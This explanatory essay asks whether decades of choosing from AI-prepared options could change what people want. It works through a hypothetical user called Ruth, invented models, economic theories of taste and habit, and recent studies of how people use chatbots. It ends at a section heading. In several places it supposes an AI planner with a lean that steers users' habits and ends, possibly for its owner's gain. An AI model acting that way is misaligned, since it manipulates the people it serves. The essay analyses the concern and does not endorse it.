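# Can decades of choosing from AI-prepared options change what people want?

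## How a long run of AI-prepared choices could change what people want

An AI planner is an AI system that works out possible courses of action for a person or group and presents them for a choice. Examples include a chatbot that suggests three ways to spend a free weekend and a coding program that lists ways to fix a fault. People seem to decide what they want while the planner finds ways of getting it, but there is disagreement about whether this remains true over many years. Some expect people's individual choices to change but their wants to stay the same. Others expect whoever supplies the options to end up shaping the wants. Still others hold that people have always formed their wants by choosing, so only the way they choose matters.

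Philosophers, economists and psychologists all study how preferences change. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli ask what preference change is, how to model it, and how a person can choose rationally when her preferences might change. Nobody has followed people through decades of choosing from AI-prepared options, because general-purpose chatbots reached the public only at the end of 2022. Any account of the long-run effects therefore has to rest on older evidence and short experiments with AI systems.

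### A running example

Suppose a woman called Ruth starts using an AI planner for her free time and money at thirty-five. Once a month she tells it that she wants to see her friends, keep fit and save money. It gives her three plans, and she picks one. Over thirty years she makes all 360 choices herself.

Ruth's requests are her *ends*, the things she wants for their own sake or the goals she sets for the planner. The planner supplies the *means*, the ways of reaching those ends, such as a hill walk, a concert or a supper at home. A *taste* is how much she prefers one thing to another, such as concerts to walks. Tastes are narrower than ends and change more quickly.

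The three plans make up the *option set*, along with their wording, their order and any default, meaning the plan that goes ahead if she does nothing. Ruth's planner has a *lean*, an option it tends to favour in what it shows or argues. It puts outings that need a ticket above walks and suppers. Real systems have leans too. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that three AI assistants had stable favourites even when questions were worded differently.

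Ruth's tastes would probably change first. After some years of going to concerts, she may like them more than she did. One of her goals would have changed if she now asked for new places and events where she once asked for time with her friends.

### Four things that look alike

If Ruth used to prefer walks and now picks the concert plan ten months out of twelve, a change in what she wants is only one of several possible explanations.

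A *framing effect* occurs when the way options are presented changes a choice, even though the options themselves stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a problem about a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, with the outcomes described as deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option. The students answered a brief questionnaire in a classroom, and the result gives no reason to think that the wording changed how they valued lives afterwards.

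Wording can also sway AI models, so the way Ruth words her request could tilt the plans before she sees them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. It set a threshold of ten points for the gap between gain wording and loss wording. The gap fell within that threshold in two of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Wording still swayed the model in ten, and the other six were inconclusive.

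A corrected belief can also change what Ruth picks without changing what she wants. If the planner tells her that a concert hall has opened ten minutes away and that tickets cost less than she thought, she may switch to a concert because she wanted a cheap evening with friends all along. Philosophers call such a preference derived, because it follows from a deeper preference together with a belief, and it changes when the belief changes. A fundamental preference doesn't follow from any other preference. But news can change a fundamental preference directly. Someone who learns that a close friend has died may stop wanting company, though she has learnt nothing new about company.

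People's reports of how much they like something also vary from day to day, even when their liking doesn't change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) study how recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed shows next, might change people's tastes. They model a rating as liking plus random error. If Ruth rates walks seven out of ten in March and six in June, the one-point difference may be only random error.

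A *preference change* is a change in what a person wants that lasts after the option set that caused it is gone. If Ruth's preferences had changed, she would like concerts more and walks less even on a day when no planner had shown her anything. One possible route is choice-induced preference change, which means liking a thing more because one chose it, or less because one rejected it. Economists have often used "prefers" as shorthand for "chooses when both are available", and under that usage a choice swayed by the options shown already counts as a changed preference. Distinguishing the two requires the other common usage, in which a preference is a state of mind that lasts from one choice to the next.

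### The carry-over test

The definition points to a test: remove the planner, offer neutral options, and see whether the difference remains.

A test of Ruth's preferences would go roughly as follows. The testers would stop her monthly plans and wait some weeks, because a choice made straight after using an AI system may reflect recency, a limit that *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports for its own early experiments. They would then offer her a list of ways to spend a free month, including some that the planner rarely showed. The list would use plain wording and random order, with no default or recommended plan. Ruth would get the same facts about prices and distances as everyone else who takes the test. The testers would repeat it on several days and average her answers. The neutral list removes bias from how the options are presented, the shared facts remove differences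 in belief, and the averaging reduces noise.

The test needs to be slightly different for ends, because any list Ruth chose from would itself be a set of options. She would write down her aims for the coming year on a blank page, and someone would compare them with what she wrote at thirty-five.

If Ruth wants different things at sixty-five than she did at thirty-five, that is little evidence on its own that her planner changed her, because people's wants change anyway. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that have to keep up with a user's changing preferences, draws on psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, roles and life events. Detecting the planner's effect therefore requires comparing Ruth with similar people who chose without a leaning planner.

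Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set a precedent in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by asking how users' preferences would evolve under a recommender that picks items at random. They called the result "natural preference shifts" and proposed flagging any recommender whose effects depart far from such a baseline. They worked in simulation, so no real person had to use the random recommender. The equivalent comparison for Ruth would be a person whose planner draws its three plans at random from a wide pool, and few people would put up with that for thirty years.

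### Push and decay

How big could a carried-over difference become? Let the *shift* be the gap between how much Ruth likes concerts and how much she would have liked them without the planner, on a ten-point scale. Each month's option set adds a small *push*. Each month a share of the existing shift also fades, and that share is the *decay*. Then:

shift next month = (1 − decay) × shift now + push

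All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the rule behaves and estimate nothing about real people.

A push of 0.01 points a month is far too small for Ruth to notice. The resulting shift grows until the amount that fades each month equals the push, so it levels off at the push divided by the monthly decay rate. If 10% of the shift fades each month, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 0.10 points, and Ruth is close to it within three years. If 1% fades each month, the limit is 1 point, and the shift reaches about 0.97 points after 360 months. With no decay, it would reach 3.6 points in the same time.

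Those figures assume that every push goes the same way. If a coin toss decides each month whether the push is up or down, the pushes mostly cancel. The shift then averages zero, and its typical size (the root-mean-square) settles at push ÷ √(1 − (1 − decay)²). At 1% decay that is about 0.07 points, a fourteenth of the shift from a steady push.

| Decay per month | Shift after 1 month | After 12 months | After 360 months | A year after the planner stops | Typical shift after 360 months if direction is random |
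|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

*Invented numbers: a push of 0.01 points a month on a ten-point liking scale.*

The total shift therefore depends on the size of each push, how fast it decays, and how constant its direction is. The pushes need not all go the same way. If 60 in every 100 favour concerts and 40 go against them, the average push is 0.002 points towards concerts. At 1% decay, the average shift after thirty years is then about 0.19, well above the 0.07 that chance alone would typically produce. A stable lean is one reason the pushes might mostly go the same way, but whether real planners push wants in one direction needs separate evidence.

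The table also shows that a short study can reveal little about the long run. The two decay rates give the same shift after one month, and shifts of 0.027 and 0.030 after three months, but after thirty years one shift is almost ten times the other. A month-long experiment can measure the push, but to learn about the decay, researchers have to stop the planner and measure again later.

The push-and-decay rule is a simplification, and other rules give different results. Curmei and colleagues use a rule of nearly the same form for the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like a thing more the more often they meet it. In their rule, each item moves a person's liking a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward that item. Nothing pulls liking back toward the person's original taste, so a system that showed one thing forever would eventually bring liking all the way to it, whatever the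 fraction. The push-and-decay rule includes that pull, so Ruth drifts back once the planner stops. Curmei and colleagues model a return to a baseline separately, as hedonic adaptation. Which rule describes real people better depends on whether changes in taste last for decades or fade.

The same work describes an experiment in which people saw pictures of made-up products in various proportions. Each further exposure raised a product's attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.03 where the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Both figures are larger than the invented push of 0.01, so that push is not unreasonably large. But they are gains per viewing, and how much of each gain lasts until the next month is a separate question.

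*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far an AI system may move a person's preferences from the path they would have taken under a baseline system. It sets a maximum for any single step and a budget for the total over a period. Ruth's case shows why the budget is needed, because small steps can add up without any of them breaking the limit. If the cap were 0.05 points a month, another invented figure, her planner would stay within it in each of the 360 months.

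### How far people already divide the work this way

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people held with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concerned matters such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

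This only roughly resembles Ruth's arrangement. Choosing an approach is a decision about means, while deciding what counts as done is close to a decision about ends, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made may include both. The count also doesn't record who drew up the options. A user who takes the top item from a list that Claude wrote appears to have made the decision. Where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each user turn led to about 16 actions, compared with about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Anthropic was studying its own product, left out non-interactive use, and acknowledges that its classifiers are hard to validate at scale.

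Questions about private life are closer to Ruth's. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted messages to chatbots by what the user wanted the system to do. When a person has to choose an action, they call the chatbot a "Strategist", like Ruth's planner, if the person asks for approaches or options to weigh, and a "Decision-maker" if the person asks for a single course of action.

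The researchers collected labels that 52 people donated from their own chat histories, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of Decision-maker requests rose over time (correlation 0.72), and the share of Strategist requests fell (−0.63). In a sample of about 60,000 prompts from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection, the Strategist share also fell, while requests to interpret or judge a situation grew.

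If the trend is general, Ruth is a conservative example, because she at least has three plans to compare each month instead of a single answer. Some people also ask the system to choose their goals as well as how to reach them. One of the paper's sample Decision-maker questions is "What should my fitness goals be?"

Part of the pattern seems to come from how people see AI. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people talk through a personal decision with an AI system, which some of them believed was another person. Requests for a decision made up 13.9% of messages from people who knew they were talking to an AI and 8.1% from those who thought they were talking to a person. People were also poor judges of their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most, and Decision-maker ranked fourth in their self-reports but first in their histories. After seeing the analysis,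 23 said they used AI more than they would like.

The donors are a small, narrow sample. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, all of them English speakers in the United States. An AI model did the sorting, though two human annotators largely agreed with it. The larger problem is that people can ask an AI for advice without following it. Someone may ask a chatbot to plan her evening, read the plan and go for a walk instead. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint that calls for research on the subject, describes more and more people consulting AI systems before, alongside or instead of using their own judgment, but it still finds the evidence for actual delegation "uneven".

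## The view that ends hold steady while choices are steered

The best argument for expecting people to want the same things at sixty-five as at thirty-five comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones, before concluding that people now want something else.

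People obviously come to like some activities, such as concerts and walks, more than they did. The claim is about what people use these activities to produce. In this theory, nobody wants a concert ticket for its own sake. People combine the things they buy with their own time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as music appreciation or social distinction. Stigler and Becker assume that a person's *utility function*, the rule by which the person ranks different combinations of commodities, is fixed. Each commodity also has a *shadow price*, which is the money and time a person needs to produce one more unit. Shadow prices change often, and the theory uses these changes to explain why people's choices change.

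### Learning to enjoy music

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He put this down to a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker explain the same fact without assuming such a change. In their account, the appreciation a person gets from an hour of music depends on her "music capital", the skill she has built up through education and earlier listening.

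Suppose Ruth gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music at thirty-five and three units after some years of concerts. If she values an hour at £15, the cost of a unit has fallen from £15 to £5. These numbers, like all of Ruth's, are invented. She now consumes more music appreciation for the same reason she would buy more apples if their price fell by two-thirds, and her ranking of music against everything else can stay the same.

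This account has implications that don't follow from simply saying that tastes change. An hour of listening today also makes later hours more rewarding, and that benefit shrinks as fewer years remain, so people have the most reason to build up the skill when they are young. The same reasoning explains why young people adapt faster to a new environment, since older people have skills suited to the old one and less time to benefit from learning new ones. Someone who first used a planner at sixty-five should therefore change her habits less than Ruth did, even if the two women have identical tastes.

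Stigler and Becker similarly argue that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, whereas Galbraith held that it creates wants. If Ruth believes that a £30 ticket buys two units of good company, a unit costs her £15. If her planner's description persuades her that it buys three, the cost falls to £10 and she goes more often. The theory applies whether or not the description is true, because the relevant knowledge may be "real or fancied". Ruth could therefore act on false beliefs for thirty years without her ends changing, and the view does not guarantee that she would be well served.

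### The habit stock

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the idea of accumulated skill into a general model of habit. A person's enjoyment at any moment depends on three quantities: her current consumption of the habit-forming good (*c*), her consumption of everything else (*y*), and a *habit stock* (*S*) left by her past consumption of the good. In monthly steps, the stock follows the rule:

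S next month = (1 − d) × S now + c

Here *d* is the share of the stock that wears off each month. Becker and Murphy write the rule in continuous time and also let people spend money or effort to change how fast the stock wears off.

The push-and-decay rule for Ruth's liking has the same form, but there the liking itself accumulates. In Becker and Murphy's model, experience accumulates, while the rule that turns experience into enjoyment stays fixed.

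Suppose Ruth chooses one outing a month, a fifth of her stock wears off each month, and she has never been to a concert. A walk always gives her 6 points of enjoyment. A concert gives 5 points plus 2 for each unit of stock. If she chooses a concert every month, the first three months look like this:

| Month | Stock at the start | Enjoyment from a concert | Enjoyment from a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
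| January | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| February | (0.8 × 0) + 1 = 1 | 7 | 6 |
| March | (0.8 × 1) + 1 = 1.8 | 8.6 | 6 |

If Ruth considers only the current month, she takes the walk in January. Her stock stays at zero, so she faces the same choice in February and takes the walk again. If she looks three months ahead, she compares 20.6 points from concerts with 18 from walks and chooses the concerts. The January concert is worth 5 points on the night and adds 2 points to the February concert and 1.6 to the March one. Becker and Murphy treat such later gains as a discount on today's price. For a harmful good such as cigarettes, they add the later losses to the price.

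By March a friend might say that Ruth had come to prefer concerts. Becker and Murphy would say that she was getting more out of them under the same rule she started with. They call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Their examples include religion and jogging as well as heroin.

### What this means for someone with an AI planner

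On this view, a planner changes the means that Ruth is used to. It tells her about concerts and makes them easier to find and book, and each one she attends adds to her stock. She still wants to see her friends, keep fit and save money. If the planner disappeared after the March concert, her stock would start to fade from 2.44. After eight months without a concert, she would again enjoy a walk more. A carry-over test run a few weeks after the planner stopped would therefore find a real difference in her tastes. Stigler and Becker could accept that result and still deny that her ends had changed.

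Ruth can also change planner if hers serves her badly. Stigler and Becker's analysis of why shoppers stay with one supplier suggests how often she would look around. Searching costs time, so it pays to search occasionally and rely on the result in between. If a search costs C, each purchase costs p, and the supplier's price drifts upwards by a share δ between purchases, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately:

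√(2C ÷ (δ × p))

Suppose Ruth spends £100 a month through her planner, its plans get 1% worse each month, and comparing planners takes time she values at £50. She should compare planners about every ten months. If the plans get only 0.25% worse each month, she should compare about every twenty months. Even though she checks less often, she loses less to the worsening plans, about 2.4% of her spending on average instead of 4.5%.

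Stigler and Becker were writing about prices, which a shopper can compare. Ruth would have more trouble noticing that her plans had begun to fit her goals less well, particularly if she relies on the planner for information about the alternatives.

### Could any evidence count against it?

Suppose that Ruth, at sixty-five, writes on a blank page that she wants to discover new places, and doesn't mention her friends. A defender of fixed tastes can explain this apparent change of ends by saying that she has always wanted stimulation or social distinction, and that new places have become her easiest way of getting it. If nobody can find a change in skills or prices that would explain the shift, the defender can suppose that an unobserved one occurred. *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs, 2021) models virtue as a form of human capital, and so as a tool rather than a taste. If being a good person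 can count as a means to something else, it is hard to name an end that couldn't be treated the same way.

Stigler and Becker accept much of this. They say their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by whether it yields more useful results than its rival. They think the rival does worse on this point, because a theorist who can invoke changed tastes has "endless degrees of freedom" and can explain anything. Explanations based on prices and incomes must at least fit the rule that people buy less of a thing as its price rises.

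That is a good reason for economists to look for price explanations first, but a weaker reason to believe that wants never change, because a researcher who rules out changed tastes in advance will not find any.

Becker and Murphy make testable predictions. If Ruth looks ahead and learns that concert tickets will double in price next year, she should go to fewer concerts now, since each one would increase her appetite for something about to become expensive. If she acts on habit alone, she will cut back only when the price rises. By one estimate Becker and Murphy cite, smoking per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health in 1964. They take this as evidence that most smokers did consider distant consequences.

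Later tests partly support the prediction about future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* showed that earlier results in its favour were "very fragile". It then used monthly data to examine cigarette consumption when states had enacted tax increases but not yet imposed them, and found that consumption fell after the announcements, as the theory predicts. Dragone and Raggi (2018), in *Testing Rational Addiction*, criticise the standard statistical method, which relates consumption in three adjacent periods, because its equation also describes consumption that grows without limit. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones.

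However, all these tests concern foresight, and a short-sighted person can still have a fixed utility function. Ruth's function is the same whether she looks only at January or three months ahead. Even a perfect result on future prices would not show whether anyone's deeper wants stay the same for thirty years.

Becker and Murphy say their dispute with theories of changing preferences is about more than wording. They contrast their model with accounts in which two personalities with different preferences compete for control of one person, and the one that wants to stop drinking joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. Their own model has one person with one consistent plan. When a smoker says that she wants to stop but can't, they take her to mean that she will stop once she finds a way to raise the long-term benefit far enough above the short-term cost. The same reading would imply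 that the chat-history donors who said they used AI more than they would like haven't yet found an easy enough way to cut down. It is hard to think of anything these donors could say that would show otherwise.

### Who decides which habits form

A different objection is that even a fixed utility function may give little protection against steering. In the example above, Ruth prefers a concert to a walk whenever her stock is above half a unit. Suppose she considers only the current month, and in January her planner books a concert by default. Her stock rises to 1, the February concert is worth 7 points, and she chooses concerts from then on. Without that one default, she would have chosen walks every month for thirty years, even though her utility function would have been the same.

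This also happens outside the simplified example. Becker and Murphy find that where past use strongly raises the appeal of present use, there can be a tipping point. Consumption falls towards zero below it and climbs to a high, steady level above it. They conclude that temporary events, such as severe stress or adolescent peer pressure, can leave even forward-looking people with a permanent habit.

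Economists answer this by appealing to foresight. If Ruth looks three months ahead, she chooses concerts with or without the default, because she takes into account that they will grow on her. But she has to know in advance that they will, and she has to know what she would have gained from activities the planner never listed. If singing in a choir would have suited her better, she has no past experience of choirs from which to learn that.

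Her freedom to change planners helps less than it seems to, for a related reason. She judges her plans by how much she enjoys them, and ten years of concerts have made her enjoy concerts more. She isn't disappointed, so she has little reason to switch. If she does, she takes the stock with her and will probably ask the new planner for concerts.

Becker himself later gave other people a large part in building the stock. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) said that the past can cast "a long shadow on attitudes and values". He described parents who try to instil guilt, duty and love in their children so that the children will look after them in old age. He thought that influencing people's preferences through their experiences could be the most effective way to secure such a commitment. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) distinguished personal capital,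 which comes from a person's own past, from social capital, which comes from the influence of others, and used both to analyse advertising and peer pressure.

With these additions the function stays fixed, but it determines less, since much of what a person ends up enjoying now depends on who shaped her experience. Ruth is an adult who chose her own planner, and the habits and skills she already had at thirty-five should make her harder to shape than a child. But Becker also argued that parents try less hard to cultivate their children's loyalty when a pension scheme makes the parents less dependent on it. By the same reasoning, a planner's owner would try harder to build a habit in Ruth the more the owner stood to gain from it.

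## The view that whoever supplies the options comes to shape the ends

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that companies were already cultivating wants in adults on a huge scale. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, attacked a common defence of economic growth. On that defence, people's wants stay urgent however rich they become, so producing the goods that satisfy them stays urgent too. His argument has four steps:

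1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods satisfy.
2. A want can support that case only if the production that satisfies it didn't create it.
3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
4. So the urgency of those wants can't justify the production.

Galbraith defends the second step with a story about a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. If he raised the demons himself, and every shirt stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith therefore objects to a process that creates the wants it satisfies, not to wants with odd or even immoral origins. He also makes a much stronger claim, that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them. Hayek replies that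 people learn nearly all their wants from others, which weakens this stronger claim more than it weakens the objection to the process.

For the third step, Galbraith points to envy and advertising. People want what their neighbours buy, and companies spend heavily on creating desire for what they make. A later edition puts total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though he concedes that some of it served other purposes. The figure shows that companies expected advertising to be profitable, but it would also be profitable if it only won customers from rivals or told people what was on sale. Spending alone therefore can't establish how many wants advertising created.

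An AI planner could likewise create the wants it satisfies. If Ruth's planner taught her to want concerts, its makers couldn't cite her enjoyment of them as proof that it serves her well. Galbraith also thought that a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food, and that persuasion works only on people who "do not already know what they want". Someone who asks a chatbot for three ways to spend a free weekend is close to being such a person.

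But his examples are things like breakfast cereal and detergent, and someone who thinks people's ends are fixed could accept them all as changes in tastes or in beliefs about products.

### Small steps to a place she would have refused

Galbraith complained that economics textbooks still treated wants as independent of production. In the 1970s a few economists built models without that assumption. Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, and von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, let a person's demand depend on her past consumption as well as on prices and income. Economists call such preferences endogenous, because the economy partly produces them. In these models, experience changes how a person ranks concerts against other things, whereas in Becker and Murphy's model it changes how much enjoyment a concert yields under a fixed rule.

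Suppose Ruth has ten free evenings a month and spends each one either at supper with friends or alone at a concert. She has an ideal number of concerts, which depends on last month:

ideal this month = 2 + 0.75 × concerts last month

Each month the planner offers her as many concerts as the month before, or one more. She always takes the plan closest to her ideal. Last month she went to one concert.

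| Month | Concerts last month | Ideal this month | Plans offered | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 2.75 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| February | 2 | 3.5 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| March | 3 | 4.25 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| April | 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| May | 5 | 5.75 | 5 or 6 | 6 |

*Invented numbers.*

By May she has six concerts and four suppers a month. If the planner had offered her this in January, when she had one concert and her ideal was 2.75, she would have refused, because six is further from 2.75 than one is. She approved every step along the way. She wouldn't approve the same steps in reverse, because at six concerts her ideal is 6.5 and any plan with fewer looks worse to her.

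Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, treats a change like this as progress. If a person can move from one way of living to another by steps she approves of at the time, but can't return by such steps, he counts the second way of living as better. He notes that Prussian kings had to work hard to make their subjects eat potatoes, which the subjects then preferred to other staples. He calls such tastes adaptive, meaning that people value a way of living more once they have it. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but prefers Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there.

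The example also shows a limit on the planner's power. If Ruth could pick any number of concerts each month, she would gradually choose more without the planner's help and settle at six or seven, where no other whole number is closer to her ideal. The planner has more influence over which activities get the chance to grow on her, as when it booked her first concert by default. Von Weizsäcker recognises that where a person ends up can depend on the tastes she started with. When it does, he thinks she is very likely to end up with something better than similar options but worse than the best she could have had.

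A planner might be able to lead Ruth almost anywhere through switches she welcomes. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote the philosopher Jon Elster on a childhood fantasy of a landscape in which he could walk from any point to any other without going uphill, because the contours changed as he walked. Von Weizsäcker gives a case that comes close to this. After a period of walks, Ruth ranks concerts above walks and walks above choir. After a period of concerts, she ranks choir first, then concerts, then walks. After a period in the choir, she ranks walks first, then choir, then concerts. She would therefore happily switch from walks to concerts, from concerts to choir, and from choir back to walks. If the planner charged a fee for each switch, she would pay three fees and end up where she began.

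He excludes such circles by assuming that tastes change smoothly, that people prefer more of everything, and that their rankings shift in a regular way. Economists have disputed how far these assumptions rule out circles. In a 1971 paper, von Weizsäcker proved his result for two goods and conjectured that it held for more. Pollak gave a counterexample in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*. Albert and Hahnel concluded that models of unthinking habit were of little use for judging how well an economy serves people. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker proved the result for any number of goods, under additional conditions.

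If those conditions hold, whoever supplies Ruth's options can speed up the change in her tastes but can't lead her back to where she started. He also describes people with the opposite taste, who value change for its own sake. A supplier could lead them through a series of apparent improvements without making anything better.

### How an institution gets into what people want

Pollak and von Weizsäcker describe the effect of past consumption on preferences but not how it comes about. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Bowles reviewed evidence from psychology, history and experiments and identified five ways markets and other economic institutions affect preferences. The table applies each to Ruth, using hypothetical cases.

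| Route | What the institution changes | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | How people understand the choice in front of them | She sees suppers listed with prices and starts to compare friends by cost |
| Motivation | Whether people feel competent and in charge of what they do | She used to enjoy arranging suppers, and that pleasure goes when the planner does it |
| Norms | Who meets whom, how often, and whether a good reputation pays | She meets more strangers once and has less reason to return an invitation |
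| Tasks | What people practise every day, and with it their abilities and values | She gets better at picking plans and worse at thinking them up |
| Cultural transmission | How people learn values, at home, at school and by copying others | Her nieces learn what a good weekend is from her planner's suggestions |

Bowles finds most of these effects plausible, but says that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He also sets a test much like the carry-over test, in which a changed preference has to explain what a person does in situations other than the one that produced it. Framing alone would fail this test, but he includes it because he uses "preferences" broadly, for anything about a person that, along with her beliefs and abilities, accounts for what she does.

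To test whether tasks can change values, Breer and Locke (1965), whose work Bowles cites, gave people different sets of tasks and looked for changes in values that seemed unrelated to the work. They reported that in under four hours, without mentioning family or way of life, they had changed attitudes ranging from how best to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. If that is right, a planner could change Ruth's ends through the kind of work it leaves her to do, without recommending any. But a change made in an afternoon may not last, and picking an outing once a month is a much smaller task than an afternoon of steady work.

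Bowles also puts less emphasis on advertising than Galbraith does. Where studies exist, he finds that other influences look at least as powerful as advertising and deliberate indoctrination. He compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent, which people do without anyone persuading them to.

Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, call the sort of person this view implies an "enculturated actor". Standard economics assumes a rational actor with stable preferences, and early behavioural economics, including the work on framing, added an actor whom the moment of choice can sway. The enculturated actor is shaped more deeply, by the social setting she has grown used to and by her mental models, which are the categories, identities and stories through which she makes sense of what she sees.

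Their example is a man called Fred, who has a scrupulously honest side and a less honest one. Cues can sway him toward either on a given day. Then Fred goes to work for an international bank at a time when the norms against cheating clients are lax. More and more situations bring out his less honest side, and after years of such cues that side becomes the dominant one.

For Ruth, the categories may matter more than any single plan. If her planner has always sorted her life into "social", "fitness" and "money", a slow walk with an old friend scores poorly on all three, and she may come to think of it as a wasted afternoon. But Hoff and Stiglitz mostly describe whole societies, where parents, neighbours and employers share a way of seeing things and reinforce it. Ruth's planner is one influence among many. The comparison is closer if a few planners serve most of the people she knows.

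### Giving up on what nobody offers

People can stop wanting something because they no longer expect to get it. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, and he means something narrower than von Weizsäcker does. The fox's want shrinks to fit what he thinks he can have. Elster was arguing against the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them.

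If Ruth has never thought of joining a choir and her planner never lists one, she has missed something but hasn't given up a want. The fable fits if instead she used to want to sing, looked for a choir in her plans month after month, concluded that there was none nearby that she could afford, and now says that choirs are for show-offs.

The same could happen to one of Ruth's ends. Evenings with friends are hard for a planner to arrange, because other people have to be free. Suppose most of her plans leave these evenings out. After some years she comes to believe that everyone is too busy, and then that she was never very sociable. At sixty-five she leaves friends off her blank page.

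Unlike the fox, Ruth has a way out, because she can type "find me a choir" or ring a friend. A mistaken belief about what is possible stops her, so correcting it might bring the want back. It is hard to guess how readily the want would return, particularly if her friends have drifted away in the meantime.

People also sensibly adjust their wants on purpose. If Ruth's knees give out, she may decide to care less about hill walking and take up painting. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a clear line between character planning and the fox's change. The line can't simply be that the fox's change is unconscious, because people don't consciously work up an appetite for dinner either, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their independence. Colburn's own answer is that the fox's change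 has an explanation that holds only while the fox is unaware of it. The fox can believe that the grapes are sour, but he can hardly believe that he finds them sour because they are out of reach.

On that account, Ruth's case depends on whether she could accept the true explanation. If she learnt that friends dropped off her list because they were awkward to schedule, and still didn't miss them, the preference would look more like her own, but if the explanation shocked her, it would look like the fox's.

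### When the measure becomes the goal

People can also keep a goal in name while what they mean by it narrows. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where people with rich and subtle values are in a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier ends up aiming for a high step count instead.

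Ruth asks her planner to help her keep fit. It needs some measure of fitness to compare three plans, so it shows an expected step count beside each one. At first she treats the count as a rough sign of what she cares about, but later she uses it to choose between plans she would otherwise find hard to compare. Swimming adds no steps, so she swims less, although it was the exercise she enjoyed most. When she writes down her aims at sixty-five, she lists "10,000 steps a day" instead of keeping fit.

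That line on the page doesn't show whether an end has changed. Steps might still be a means to her, a convenient target for staying healthy. One way to find out is to see what she does when walking no longer serves her health. Suppose a doctor tells her that walking is wearing out her knees and that swimming would do her more good. If she drops the step target, she wanted fitness all along. But if she feels that a month of swimming doesn't count, she has come to want the number for its own sake.

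A step counter can only count, but Ruth can tell an AI planner that she wants to climb the stairs without getting out of breath, and it can plan for that. If the planner kept such goals in her own words, numbers would influence her less. There is still pressure to simplify, because three plans have to fit on a screen and she has to choose between them quickly. "Saves £40" is easier to compare than "you'd have a good talk with Anna".

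Value capture would also be harder to detect than the loss of a friend or a choir, because Ruth would still sincerely say that she wants to keep fit.

### From one person's planner to a whole society

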